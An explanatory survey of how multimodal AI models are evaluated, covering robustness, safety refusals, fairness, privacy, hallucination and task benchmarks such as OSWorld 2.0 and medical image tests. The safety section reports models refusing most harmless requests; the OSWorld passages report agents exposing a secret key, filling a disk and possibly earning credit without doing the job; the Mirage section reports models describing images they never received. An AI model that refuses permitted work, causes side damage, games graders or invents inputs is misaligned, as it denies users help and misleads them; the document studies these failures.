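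Two other results are of historical interest. GPT-4V and Claude 3 did best overall and refused to describe 69.5% of pornographic or violent images on average, while most of the open models refused none. Zhang and colleagues also compared two models that used Llama 2 as their language model. mPLUG-Owl2, whose developers trained the language model further on images, correctly identified 81% of the risks in one task, while MiniGPT-4, whose developers left it unchanged, identified 43%. On a test with harmful requests, however, mPLUG-Owl2 refused only 14.5% and MiniGPT-4 refused 79.5%. Training on images seems to have improved risk recognition but weakened Llama 2's safeguards, although a comparison of two models can't rule out other causes.

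In VHELM's first results, from 2024, GPT-4o led on most aspects, but not on bias, robustness or toxicity. VHELM ranks models by win rate, the chance that a model beats another model chosen at random. Win rates make different metrics easy to combine, but they don't show whether any model is good enough. If all 22 models answered most harmful requests, the least bad of them would still have a high win rate.

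The MultiTrust team later extended its suite in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 30 models, mostly from 2024 or earlier. The paper also compares eight methods for making models more trustworthy, none of which improved every aspect of trustworthiness. The team's own method, which trains a model to reason about possible risks before answering and adds a more robust image encoder, raised LLaVA-1.5's overall score from 48.5 to 69.7 out of 100. Models from 2026 appear in narrower studies, including one on refusals that covers Qwen3.8 and Muse-Glimmer.

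### Robustness: a weak model has little to lose

The usual measure of robustness is the drop in accuracy when a tester changes the input without changing the correct answer, for instance by blurring a photograph or adding typos to the question. Xu and colleagues found drops of more than 15% for most models on unusual inputs. In MultiTrust, small deliberate changes to images cut most models' accuracy on simple objects from above 90% to below 20%.

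A small drop can simply mean that the model was poor to begin with. Suppose two models answer questions with four options:

| | Clean images | Blurred images | Drop | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 18/65 = 28% |
| Model B | 40% | 36% | 4 points | 4/15 = 27% |

Blurring the images reduces Model B's accuracy less than a quarter as much as Model A's, but both models lose almost the same share of their accuracy above the 25% chance level. Model A is also twice as accurate on the blurred images. Evaluators should report accuracy on the changed inputs as well as the drop. They should also have people answer a sample of the changed items, since blurring can remove the detail that a question asks about.

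Results for deliberately altered images depend heavily on which alterations the tester uses. In MultiTrust, two models with unusual image encoders resisted the alterations much better than others. Zhang and colleagues warn that this advantage could disappear if someone designed the alterations to target those encoders. A good score is therefore evidence of resistance to the method tested and may not apply to others.

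### Safety: harmful compliance and needless refusal

Safety tests usually count how often a model complies with harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything earns a perfect score. If a test had 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, a model that refused all 400 would get that score without helping with any of the harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Correct on harmful requests | Correct on all requests |
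|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 200 | 100% | 50% |
| Answers everything | 200 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Selective | 10 | 20 | 95% | 92.5% |

On the harmful requests alone, the model that refuses everything beats the selective one by five points, even though nobody could use it.

Real models can come fairly close to this extreme. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, such as how to create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. Given only text, Qwen3.5-9B refused 99.2% of the harmful requests but also 87.4% of the harmless ones. Gemma-3-12B refused 76.9% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The harmless requests are unusually tricky, so these models would refuse far fewer everyday requests.

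The study uses a formula from signal detection theory to measure how well refusals separate the two kinds of request:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often has a d′ of zero, whether it refuses 5% or 95% of them. From the figures above, d′ is about 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B and 2.4 for Gemma-3-12B. Gemma is therefore much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, although it would score far below Qwen on a test with only harmful requests. It fails to refuse almost a quarter of the harmful requests, which may be unacceptable for some products. Evaluators should report both refusal rates next to d′, because d′ alone doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes.

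Results from text-only safety tests may not apply when a user uploads a picture. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests when they were sent as text alone and 74.1% when the tester attached a blank image. The blank image clearly changed how readily models refused in 17 of the 22 settings tested. A safety test for a multimodal model should therefore include requests with and without images, even when the request doesn't mention an image.

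Testing models on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests makes their refusal rates easier to interpret. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs items from MOSSBench, the test of needless refusals, with harmful counterparts. Extra safety training raised refusals on both sets. Adding a general safety instruction caused more needless refusals, with Qwen3-VL refusing 40.3% of the harmless items. If a developer reports only the improvement on harmful requests, a buyer can't tell whether the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more often.

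Refusal is also an imperfect measure of safety. Xu and colleagues measured how many harmful prompts a model failed to reject and, separately, how many of its responses contained harmful content. Llama 3.2 failed to reject 44.2% of the prompts, but only 16.1% of its responses were harmful. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to reject just 23.3%, yet 21.3% of its responses were harmful, so the two measures disagree about which model is safer. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) therefore distinguishes a direct answer, a refusal and a "safe completion", which helps with the harmless part of a request without adding anything dangerous. Scoring harmful content requires a judge, however. In the blank-image study, two model judges agreed on whether the model had refused in 95.3% of about 86,000 answers, but refusal is simpler to judge than harm.

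### Fairness: gaps between groups

VHELM uses two definitions of fairness. Under counterfactual fairness, a model should give similar answers when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the dialect of the question. The second definition is based on performance disparity, a difference in accuracy between groups, for example when a model captions photographs from different parts of the world. A model can pass one test and fail the other. Xu and colleagues found no visible correlation between their measures of group and individual fairness, so a fairness score means little unless the evaluator states which definition was used.

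A model can have a small accuracy gap between groups because it is inaccurate for all of them. A model with 60% accuracy for each of two groups has no gap, while one with 92% and 88% has a gap of four points but is far better for both. Evaluators should therefore report the accuracy for each group, especially the lowest one. They also need enough images per group to measure the gap reliably. With 50 images per group and accuracy around 90%, the standard error of the gap is about six points, so a measured gap of four points could easily be due to chance.

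Another problem is that the fairness score in one MultiTrust task depends on sample size. Models judge from photographs whether people are suited to a job, and a statistical test checks whether the judgments depend on gender or age. The score is the p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the trait had no effect, and a higher value counts as fairer. Suppose a model judges 60% of men and 50% of women suitable. With 50 photographs of each, the p-value is about 0.31, which looks fair. With 500 of each, it is about 0.0015, which looks very unfair, although the gap is still ten percentage points. Reporting the gap with a margin of error avoids this.

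Some bias tests reward a model for declining to judge. VHELM includes a question about whether a pictured person is a dentist or a dental hygienist, and "Unclear" is the right answer when the picture doesn't show which. A model that always answers "Unclear" would do well on such items, so the test should also include pictures in which the answer is visible.

Models can also overcorrect for unfairness. Xu and colleagues tested for "overkill fairness", in which a model sacrifices historical or factual accuracy to appear fair, and found that image-reading models with less ordinary unfairness tended to show more overkill fairness. Averaging over topics can also hide differences. In MultiTrust, models agreed with stereotypes about age much more often than with those about gender, race or religion.

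### Privacy: disclosure of private facts

Privacy tests measure how often a model reveals private information or refuses to. MultiTrust includes requests for personal details about people in photographs and for private information visible in an image, such as text on a document. It also tests whether models can recognize private information. Their average accuracy was 72.3% when judging whether an image contained any, but only 55.3% when judging whether a question about the image would expose it.

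A model may have a low disclosure rate only because it can't read the documents. Suppose a tester shows two models 100 photographed letters. Model A can read 95 of them and reveals private facts from 19. Model B can read only 20 and reveals private facts from 16. Model B has the lower disclosure rate, 16% compared with 19%, but it reveals private facts from 80% of the letters it can read (16/20), compared with 20% for model A (19/95). If the developer improves model B's text reading, its disclosures will probably rise sharply. The tester should first use harmless questions about the same pages to check which letters each model can read, and then calculate the disclosure rate for those letters only.

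Models can also infer facts that aren't written in the image. Xu and colleagues gave models 1,816 street photographs of their own and asked where each was taken. GPT-4o named the right country for 98.2%, the right city for 60.2% and the right ZIP code for 27.1%. The same model refused to guess the age or ethnicity of people in selfies and ID photos. Its developer had evidently treated pictures of people, but not places, as sensitive, so a test with faces alone would have missed the risk. An evaluator should list the kinds of private facts that matter for the product and score each separately.

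A privacy test should also check for needless refusals by including legitimate requests. For example, a user might photograph their own insurance card and ask the model to read out the number so they can fill in a form.

### Is hallucination a lack of ability or of trustworthiness?

The surveys differ in how they classify hallucination, and so do the benchmark suites. VHELM uses POPE, a hallucination benchmark, to test visual perception. MultiTrust counts even basic object recognition toward truthfulness, so a model with poor vision scores lower on trustworthiness.

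There is a good case for treating hallucination as a lack of ability. Many false statements come from misreading the image. Visual illusions, for example, made up the largest group of GPT-4V's failures on HallusionBench. A sharper image or a better encoder can prevent such errors without changing the model's tendency to make unsupported claims. Hallucination also responds to different remedies from other trust problems. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that methods for reducing hallucination didn't reduce safety risks.

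But inability explains only why a model doesn't know something, not why it makes a claim anyway when it could say that it isn't sure. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the captioning models that hallucinated most tended to make errors that a language model would predict from the words alone, such as adding a fork to a plate of broccoli. POPE's adversarial questions show the same tendency, and descriptions of images that nobody supplied show it even more clearly. MiniGPT-4 mentioned 1,034 objects in its captions, but when Li and colleagues asked about them directly, it said that 73 were absent. If it could judge those objects correctly when asked, poor vision can't be the whole reason it mentioned them, but the figures don't show how many of the 73 were really absent.

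The two views lead to different scores. Suppose two models answer 100 questions about photographs.

| | Correct | False | Declined to answer | Accuracy | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Model B | 68 | 2 | 30 | 68% | 2% |

Suppose model A answers 80 questions correctly and 20 falsely, while model B answers 68 correctly and 2 falsely and declines the rest. A test of ability treats a declined question as a failure, so A wins by 12 points. A test of trustworthiness mainly counts false statements, so B wins. The evaluator can combine the two measures by setting a penalty for false answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a false one loses k points, A scores 80 − 20k and B scores 68 − 2k, so B is better whenever k is greater than 2/3. The right value of k depends on the use, and in medicine it is probably far above one.

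The classification also affects what a developer does next. If the problem is ability, the developer may try higher resolution, more training images or a better encoder. If the problem is unsupported claims, it makes more sense to train the model to express uncertainty and to stop rewarding confident guesses. To find out which is more likely, a tester can take a sample of invented details and ask the model about each one directly, enlarging the relevant part of the image and allowing the answer "I can't tell". If the model now answers correctly, it could perceive the image well enough and the original claim was unsupported. If it repeats the invented detail, perception is the more likely cause.

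Finally, the choice to file hallucination under ability or trustworthiness affects release decisions. Ability scores are often averaged, while trustworthiness scores more often have a minimum that a model must reach. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight dimensions with overrides, so that a critical safety failure can't disappear in an average. For a product where an invented detail could injure someone, hallucination should have a minimum, whichever category the evaluator puts it in. For other products, it can be part of the ability average.

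## Measuring performance on specific tasks

A task test measures how often a model gets one particular job right, whereas an ability test estimates what it can do in general. Evaluators need a task test when they have to decide about a single job, especially if some mistakes do far more harm than others, or when a job combines many abilities, because separate ability scores don't show how often the whole job will succeed. By September 2026, the leading models answered scientific and professional questions almost as well as people, yet none had a reported success rate above 42% on a set of long computer tasks when every detail had to be right.

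### Building a task test

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a model to read handwritten prescriptions. The tester collects every prescription from a few randomly chosen days, including the smudged ones. Two pharmacists read each prescription independently, and a third settles disagreements. If all three find a prescription illegible, it stays in the test, and the right answer is to call the doctor.

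The chain assigns a weight to each kind of error before seeing any results. Suppose it treats a wrong dose as 200 times as bad as an unnecessary call. Per 1,000 prescriptions, model A gets 2 doses wrong and makes 50 unnecessary calls, for a weighted total of 2 × 200 + 50 = 450. Model B gets 1 dose wrong and makes 200 unnecessary calls, for a weighted total of 400. B is the better choice, although it makes almost four times as many errors.

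The chain also needs a baseline, so it has its staff and its existing text-recognition software read the same prescriptions as the model. A model with a 1% error rate would be an improvement over staff who make errors on 2% of prescriptions, but worse than staff who make errors on 0.1%.

Published benchmarks usually follow only part of this procedure. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), a test of long computer tasks, reports several attempts to collect tasks from real work. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were expensive, questionnaires yielded few usable ones, and a language model proposed tasks with unrealistic files. About 90% of the final tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. The tasks resemble real work but are not a random sample of it, so a score of 40% doesn't mean a model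 can do 40% of office work.

### Academic and professional questions

MMMU, released in late 2023, has about 11,500 college-level questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks. GPT-4V answered about 56% of them correctly. Gemini 3 Pro has since scored 92.8%, which leaves little room to tell the best models apart, so testers have moved to a harder version, MMMU-Pro. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report from summer 2026, ranks Claude Opus 5 first on that version. On scientific and professional reasoning more broadly, the six models in Rasheed and colleagues' study scored between 80.5 and 86.8, compared with 88.6 for people.

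Developers now give such exams less prominence. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 nor OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes MMMU among its main results. MMMU scores only the final answer, not the explanation. It also leaves out much of what professionals do, such as choosing the relevant image and stating the problem clearly, because the exam writer has already done both.

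The Legal Agent Benchmark is closer to professional work. Each task gives the model emails, spreadsheets and other files, with a short request worded as a partner might write to a junior lawyer. A model judge checks the finished document against a median of 56 criteria per task. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria but met all of them on only 19.1% of 1,235 tasks.

If failures were independent and equally likely everywhere, a task with 56 criteria would pass about 0.5% of the time (0.908⁵⁶). The actual rate is far higher, so the failures must cluster in certain tasks, and a law firm would gain a lot from finding out which. A draft that is 91% right is useful to a lawyer who checks every draft, but a firm that sends drafts out unread should look at the 19% of tasks that pass.

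### Charts and documents

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) built *CharXiv* because earlier chart tests had made some models look better than they were. They took 174 questions from three older tests and wrote new questions about the same charts. The accuracy of one open model, SPHINX V2, fell from 63.2% to 28.7%, while that of the proprietary models changed little. The researchers suspect that the open models had trained on charts and questions very similar to those in the older tests.

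CharXiv has 2,323 charts from scientific papers in eight subjects. Graduate students picked charts that looked different from those already chosen, so the set is varied but doesn't show how common each kind of chart is. Each chart has four descriptive questions, about things like titles and axis labels, and one reasoning question that requires comparison or calculation. One of the four descriptive questions has no answer, for example because it asks about a legend and the chart has none. A model that always replied "not applicable" would therefore score 25% on the descriptive questions.

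A language model marks each answer right or wrong. The score doesn't record how far off a wrong number was, and the questions don't require the specialized knowledge a financial analyst or doctor would need. People scored 92.1% on the descriptive questions and 80.5% on the reasoning questions. GPT-4o, the strongest of the 24 models in the original study, scored 84.5% and 47.1%. By September 2026, all six models in Rasheed and colleagues' study had exceeded the human reference score for documents and charts. Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026), who built the MADQA document benchmark, also report that the best agents can match human accuracy.

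Specialized charts are hard for models to read without tools. Chartography has 100 tasks on charts such as survival curves, contour maps and wind roses, and experts set an acceptable range for each answer. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop the image and run code. Claude Opus 5 scored 29.6% without tools and 83.0% with them, so tools cut the gap between the models from 13 points to about 3. Buyers whose software provides such tools may have little reason to pay more for Fable 5.1 to read charts.

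Tools made almost no difference on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 professional questions about long documents. Claude Fable 5.1 met 85.4% of the grading criteria without tools and 85.1% with them. Anthropic doesn't report how many answers met every criterion, a figure that can be much lower, as in the legal results.

### Why a chart answer is wrong

A survival curve shows the share of patients still alive over time. Suppose a model is asked how much longer median survival was in group A than in group B. Answering requires knowing that median survival is the time at which a curve falls to 50%, finding those times on the chart (18 months for A and 12 for B), and subtracting to get six months. Each of the replies below would score zero.

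| Reply | Likely cause | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Misread 18 as 20 | Ask when each curve reaches 50% |
| 7 months | Subtracted wrongly | Give the two times and ask for the difference |
| 15 percentage points | Didn't know the term and compared the heights of the curves | Define median survival and repeat the question |

The reply alone is weak evidence, since a model could also reach eight months by reading both times correctly and subtracting them incorrectly. The follow-up tests distinguish between the possible causes, much as Chung and colleagues' probes did for geometry.

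GPT-4o answered 84.5% of CharXiv's descriptive questions correctly but only 47.1% of its reasoning questions. Misreading the charts could explain much of the shortfall on reasoning questions, because one such question may require several readings. If it needed three, each with an 84.5% chance of being right, the model would read all three correctly only 60% of the time (0.845³). The two scores therefore do not establish that the model read charts well but reasoned badly.

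Comparing scores on text and image versions of the same documents gives more direct evidence of how reading the page affects performance. OfficeQA Pro requires calculations based on tables in old US Treasury bulletins. Anthropic measured 67.1% for Claude Mythos 5 with the documents as extracted text. Databricks, which created the test, measured 57.9% for Claude Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, with the pages as images. The two setups may differ in other ways, but reading the pages probably accounts for much of the nine-point gap.

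### Using a computer screen

ScreenSpot-Pro tests a single step, in which the model gets a screenshot of professional software and an instruction and must point to the right button or menu. The answer is correct if the point falls inside that element. OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, all without tools.

This score doesn't measure whether a model can work out for itself what to click or notice its mistakes. With 92.7% accuracy per click and no corrections, a task of 20 clicks would succeed only 22% of the time (0.927²⁰). Real agents can undo a wrong click, so their success also depends on how well they check their work.

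OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 whole jobs, the median of which takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a written guide, matching receipts with emails and bank records, reacting to a message that arrives halfway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency. A grading program checks the final state of the files and websites against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The developers also looked for ways an agent could earn credit without doing the job. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route, a program that checks only the stops would accept a driving route.

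*RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas for the two usual scores, where N is the number of tasks and sᵢ is the credit for task i, from 0 to 1:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ N

strict score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) ÷ N

Three tasks with credits of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 give a partial score of 80 but a strict score of 33.

| Model | Source | Tasks | Partial | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
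| Claude Opus 4.8 | *OSWorld 2.0* | June release, 108 tasks | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August release with further fixes | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | August release with further fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI | August release, offline tasks only | 70.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August release, offline tasks only | 72.6% | – |

On the same tasks and settings, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 2.4 points, or about two of the 82 tasks in the offline set. A reader who compared Astra's 72.6% with Anthropic's 75.4% for Opus would instead conclude that Opus is better.

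Neither score includes cost. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt in the June tests, or roughly $350 per completed task (72.4 ÷ 0.206), and GPT-5.5 cost about $200. These figures exclude the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

Both scores also leave out damage that an agent causes while doing a task. *OSWorld 2.0* checks for this damage separately on some tasks. One agent uploaded a project successfully but exposed a secret access key in one of its files. Another saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space but still downloaded 372 MB of audio, and the disk filled up during the job.

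An ability profile can show differences between models with similar total scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score in the June tests, 49.5% and 48.9%. On tasks that need visual and spatial precision, such as technical drawing, GPT-5.5 led 51.2% to 43.9%. On tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user, Opus led 52.0% to 43.1%, though there were only six such tasks. An engineering office and a claims department might reasonably choose different models.

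A low score on tasks that require an ability doesn't prove that the agent failed for lack of that ability, because it may have failed before needing it. The researchers therefore went through the records of three models and labeled each challenge as handled, blocked (the agent failed because of it) or untested. The main weaknesses were in finding information that the instructions didn't state and keeping track of it as the situation changed. Developers can use this result to decide what to fix, which they couldn't do from a total score of 49% alone.

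### Whether general scores predict task results

Many buyers start from a general score such as the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists the ten tests in a later version of the index, which include GDP.pdf but none dedicated to medical images or to pointing at screen elements. The next table compares the earlier version used in OpenAI's results with two tests of specific tasks, BenchCAD and AutomationBench. In BenchCAD, a model writes code that rebuilds a mechanical part from pictures. AutomationBench covers professional tasks.

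| Model | Intelligence Index | BenchCAD | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 84.3% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 82.1% | 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 67.5% | 17.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 95.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 83.3% | 18.1% |

The index ranks each company's models in the same order as both task tests do, but it is a poor guide to how models from different companies compare on those tests. GPT-6 Astra is fourth of five on the index and first on both tasks. Across all five models, the rank correlation with the index is −0.1 for BenchCAD and 0.2 for AutomationBench. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are 0.3 points apart on the index, yet Astra scores more than twice as high as Sol on AutomationBench.

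Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to choose tests on which its new model did well. The models' index scores are also within five points of each other. A general score would probably predict performance on specific tasks much better over a wider range of scores, so it is useful for ruling out weak models but not for choosing among the best.

Scores on a similar but easier test can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the original OSWorld, where the median task took a person about two minutes. Its strict score on OSWorld 2.0 was 20.6%. In the June tests, the models completed fewer tasks as the tasks got longer, and those in the length comparison completed none that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

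*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether scores on text-based commonsense benchmarks improve predictions of performance on related tasks once model size and general test results are known. It makes these predictions for model families that weren't used to fit the statistical model. The benchmarks' predictive value was uneven. Evaluators of multimodal models could apply the same method to benchmarks of perception or spatial reasoning.

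All these comparisons are between tests. A better check would be to track several models in daily use, count the corrections staff make to each model's output, and see whether ranking the models by corrections gives the same order as the test.

### Medical images

Even within a single field such as medicine, a model's score on one benchmark can be a poor guide to its score on another. The table gives Rasheed and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Astra.

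| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Reference model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about medical images | 86.0 | 81.5 | 45.5 |
| Locating findings in flat images | 61.5 | 81.8 | – |
| Locating structures in 3D scans | 73.9 | 59.4 | – |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 57.1 | 82.0 |

The first row alone is not enough to conclude that the model is ready to replace doctors. Exam-style questions reward medical knowledge, and a written case history can narrow the options before the model looks at the image. Testing the model without the image would show how much the case history helps.

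The other metrics also have limitations. In 2D images, a marked area counts only if its intersection over union with the correct area is at least 0.5, so a box around the right spot gets no credit if it is too loose. The pathology score gives each class equal weight, so errors on a rare cell type count as much as errors on a common one. None of the four scores reflects how much a mistake would harm a patient.

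Designers of medical question sets also have to choose a source for the correct answers. A radiologist's report is easy to obtain but may contain errors, while a biopsy or later scan is more reliable but available only for some patients. Images from one patient should never appear in both the training and the test data, because the model might recognize the patient instead of the disease. Designers also often include far more sick patients than a clinic would see, so that they can measure missed findings precisely. This is sensible, but it means that accuracy on the test no longer applies to the clinic.

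### From accuracy to missed and false findings

Suppose we test two models on 1,000 chest X-rays, half of which show a collapsed lung. Both are 90% accurate. Model A detects 95% of the collapsed lungs (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 85% of the other patients (its specificity). Model B detects 85% and clears 95%.

A clinic examines 10,000 patients, of whom 200 (2%) have a collapsed lung. Model A misses 5% of the 200, or 10 patients, and raises false alarms for 15% of the other 9,800, or 1,470. The table also shows an emergency department where 20% of patients have the condition.

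| Setting | Model | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, 2% | A | 10 | 1,470 | 11% | 85.2% |
| Clinic, 2% | B | 30 | 490 | 26% | 94.8% |
| Emergency, 20% | A | 100 | 1,200 | 61% | 87.0% |
| Emergency, 20% | B | 300 | 400 | 81% | 93.0% |

In the clinic, a program that cleared every patient would be 98% accurate, better than either model, and would miss all 200 collapsed lungs.

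The choice between A and B depends on how much worse a missed finding is than a false alarm. In the clinic, A misses 20 fewer patients but raises 980 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm (980 ÷ 20). In the emergency department, A misses 200 fewer patients and raises 800 more false alarms, so the threshold is 4. A hospital that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should use B in the clinic and A in the emergency department.

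These figures assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but they may differ because emergency patients often have more obvious disease. Even if they are the same, a test with 500 positive images leaves A's true sensitivity uncertain. It could easily be anywhere from 93% to 97%, so A could miss 6 to 14 patients in the clinic instead of 10.

Even precise figures aren't enough to decide whether to deploy a model alongside a radiologist. Suppose the radiologist alone misses 20 of the clinic's 200 collapsed lungs. If model B detects 85% of those 20, only 3 are still missed. But if both tend to miss the same faint cases, B might detect only 5 and leave 15, with the same accuracy on the test. The radiologist would also have to review B's 490 false alarms, which could delay care for other patients. To find out whether patients benefit, the hospital has to compare radiologists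 working with and without the model, counting missed findings and measuring time to treatment.

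## Checking that a score depends on the image

The simplest check on an image benchmark is to repeat the questions without the images. In 2026, researchers did this with three leading models on three widely used benchmarks. Without the images, the models answered 32% to 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% to 25% for random guessing. Adding the images raised their accuracy by 17 to 40 percentage points. The scores therefore depend partly on the images and partly on the wording of the questions, and an evaluator needs to know how much each contributes.

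*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gives two examples of questions that can be answered without their images: "What is the capital of Nebraska?" and "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" A model may also answer correctly without the image because it memorized the question and answer during training, or because the wrong options are implausible, like many of the wrong captions in ARO.

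High accuracy without images is evidence about the test more than about the model, because a model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has it.

### MMStar's two measures

The 2024 study that introduced MMStar tested 22 text-only language models on six image benchmarks. Without the images, Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU, where chance was 22.1%. For 57.2% of the items in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, at least six of eight large language models answered correctly.

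The researchers then proposed two measures for multimodal models:

gain from the image = accuracy with images − accuracy without images

leakage = accuracy without images − accuracy of the underlying language model (or zero, if this is negative)

The underlying language model is the text model that developers used to build the multimodal one. Neither model receives an image in the second formula, so any difference between their scores must come from the later training, which may have included the test questions.

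| Model and benchmark | Language model alone | Without images | With images | Gain | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx-X-MoE, MMMU | 25.7% | 43.6% | 44.8% | 1.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-4V, MMMU | 41.2% | 45.1% | 53.6% | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4V, SEED-Bench | 10.1% | 28.4% | 71.6% | 43.2 | 18.3 |

Sphinx-X-MoE's 44.8% on MMMU looks respectable, but the images contributed only 1.2 points of it.

The leakage figures are less reliable, because a language model can score badly by refusing to answer or by using the wrong format. GPT-4 Turbo, the language model behind GPT-4V, scored 10.1% on SEED-Bench, below the 24.3% expected from guessing. With two worked examples in the prompt, it scored 26.8%, which would cut GPT-4V's leakage from 18.3 points to 1.6. Two examples also raised the MMMU score of the language model behind Sphinx-X-MoE from 25.7% to 35.1%, which would cut Sphinx-X-MoE's leakage by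 about half. Some of the remaining leakage could come from better instruction following rather than memorized questions.

To build MMStar, the researchers started with 22,401 questions from the six benchmarks and removed every question that more than two of eight language models answered correctly. Three experts then chose 1,500 of the remaining 11,607. The 22 language models scored between 7.2% and 26.4% on these 1,500 questions, where chance is 24.6%, so the filter worked for the models of that time.

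Refusals can also inflate the gain from the image. GPT-4V scored 57.1% on MMStar with images and 13.5% without them, a gain of 43.6 points. Random guessing without images would have scored about 24.6%, which would have reduced the gain to 32.5 points. Evaluators should count refusals separately in the no-image test.

### MMMU-Pro's filter

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) turned MMMU into a harder test in three steps. First, four text-only models tried each question ten times, and the researchers removed every question that at least three of the models answered correctly more than five times. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions. Second, experts and language models raised the number of options from four to ten, and the experts dropped another 70 questions, which left 1,730. Third, annotators took a photograph or screenshot of every question, so that a model also has to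 read the question from the picture. The official score is the average of the scores on the ten-option version and the picture version.

Repeating each question makes the filter less sensitive to lucky guesses. A model that makes a new random guess among four options on each of ten tries will be right more than five times only about 2% of the time, and three such models will almost never all do so.

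GPT-4o scored 64.7% on the selected questions with four options and 54.0% with ten. About half of this drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. A model that knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 65% with four options and 59% with ten. The other five points presumably come from the new options making elimination harder.

Such a filter removes only the questions that the filtering models can answer without the image. Newer models contain more knowledge and may have been trained on the published questions, so a benchmark that passed in 2024 needs to be checked again now.

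### Images that nobody supplied

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues reported in *Mirage* that leading models often describe images they never received. They put 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without attaching an image. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate was 90% to 100% for most models.

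The models gave specific answers. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, "BYR 3342". When asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Ordinary hallucination adds false details to a real input, but here the models made up the image itself.

Gemini 3 Pro also reported disease more often than normal results when asked to diagnose missing medical images. Asadi and colleagues asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five image types, and common answers included heart attack and melanoma. They told the model that one image was attached, so this result applies best to cases where an upload fails unnoticed.

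*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes this to training data, which almost never include a question whose image is missing or wrong. A model therefore gets no practice in detecting the problem, and it answers as though it had been given the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. People tend to save and publish images that show something noteworthy, which would explain the surplus of disease in the answers.

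### Scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then tested four models on six benchmarks with the images removed and the prompts unchanged. Three of the benchmarks were medical or biological, and two used video. The researchers calculated what they call a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

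These ratios make the problem look worse than it is because they include correct random guesses. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consists of yes/no questions. If a model scored 70% on it with images and guessed at random without them, scoring about 50%, its mirage score would be 50/70, or 71%, even though it had learned nothing from the wording of the questions.

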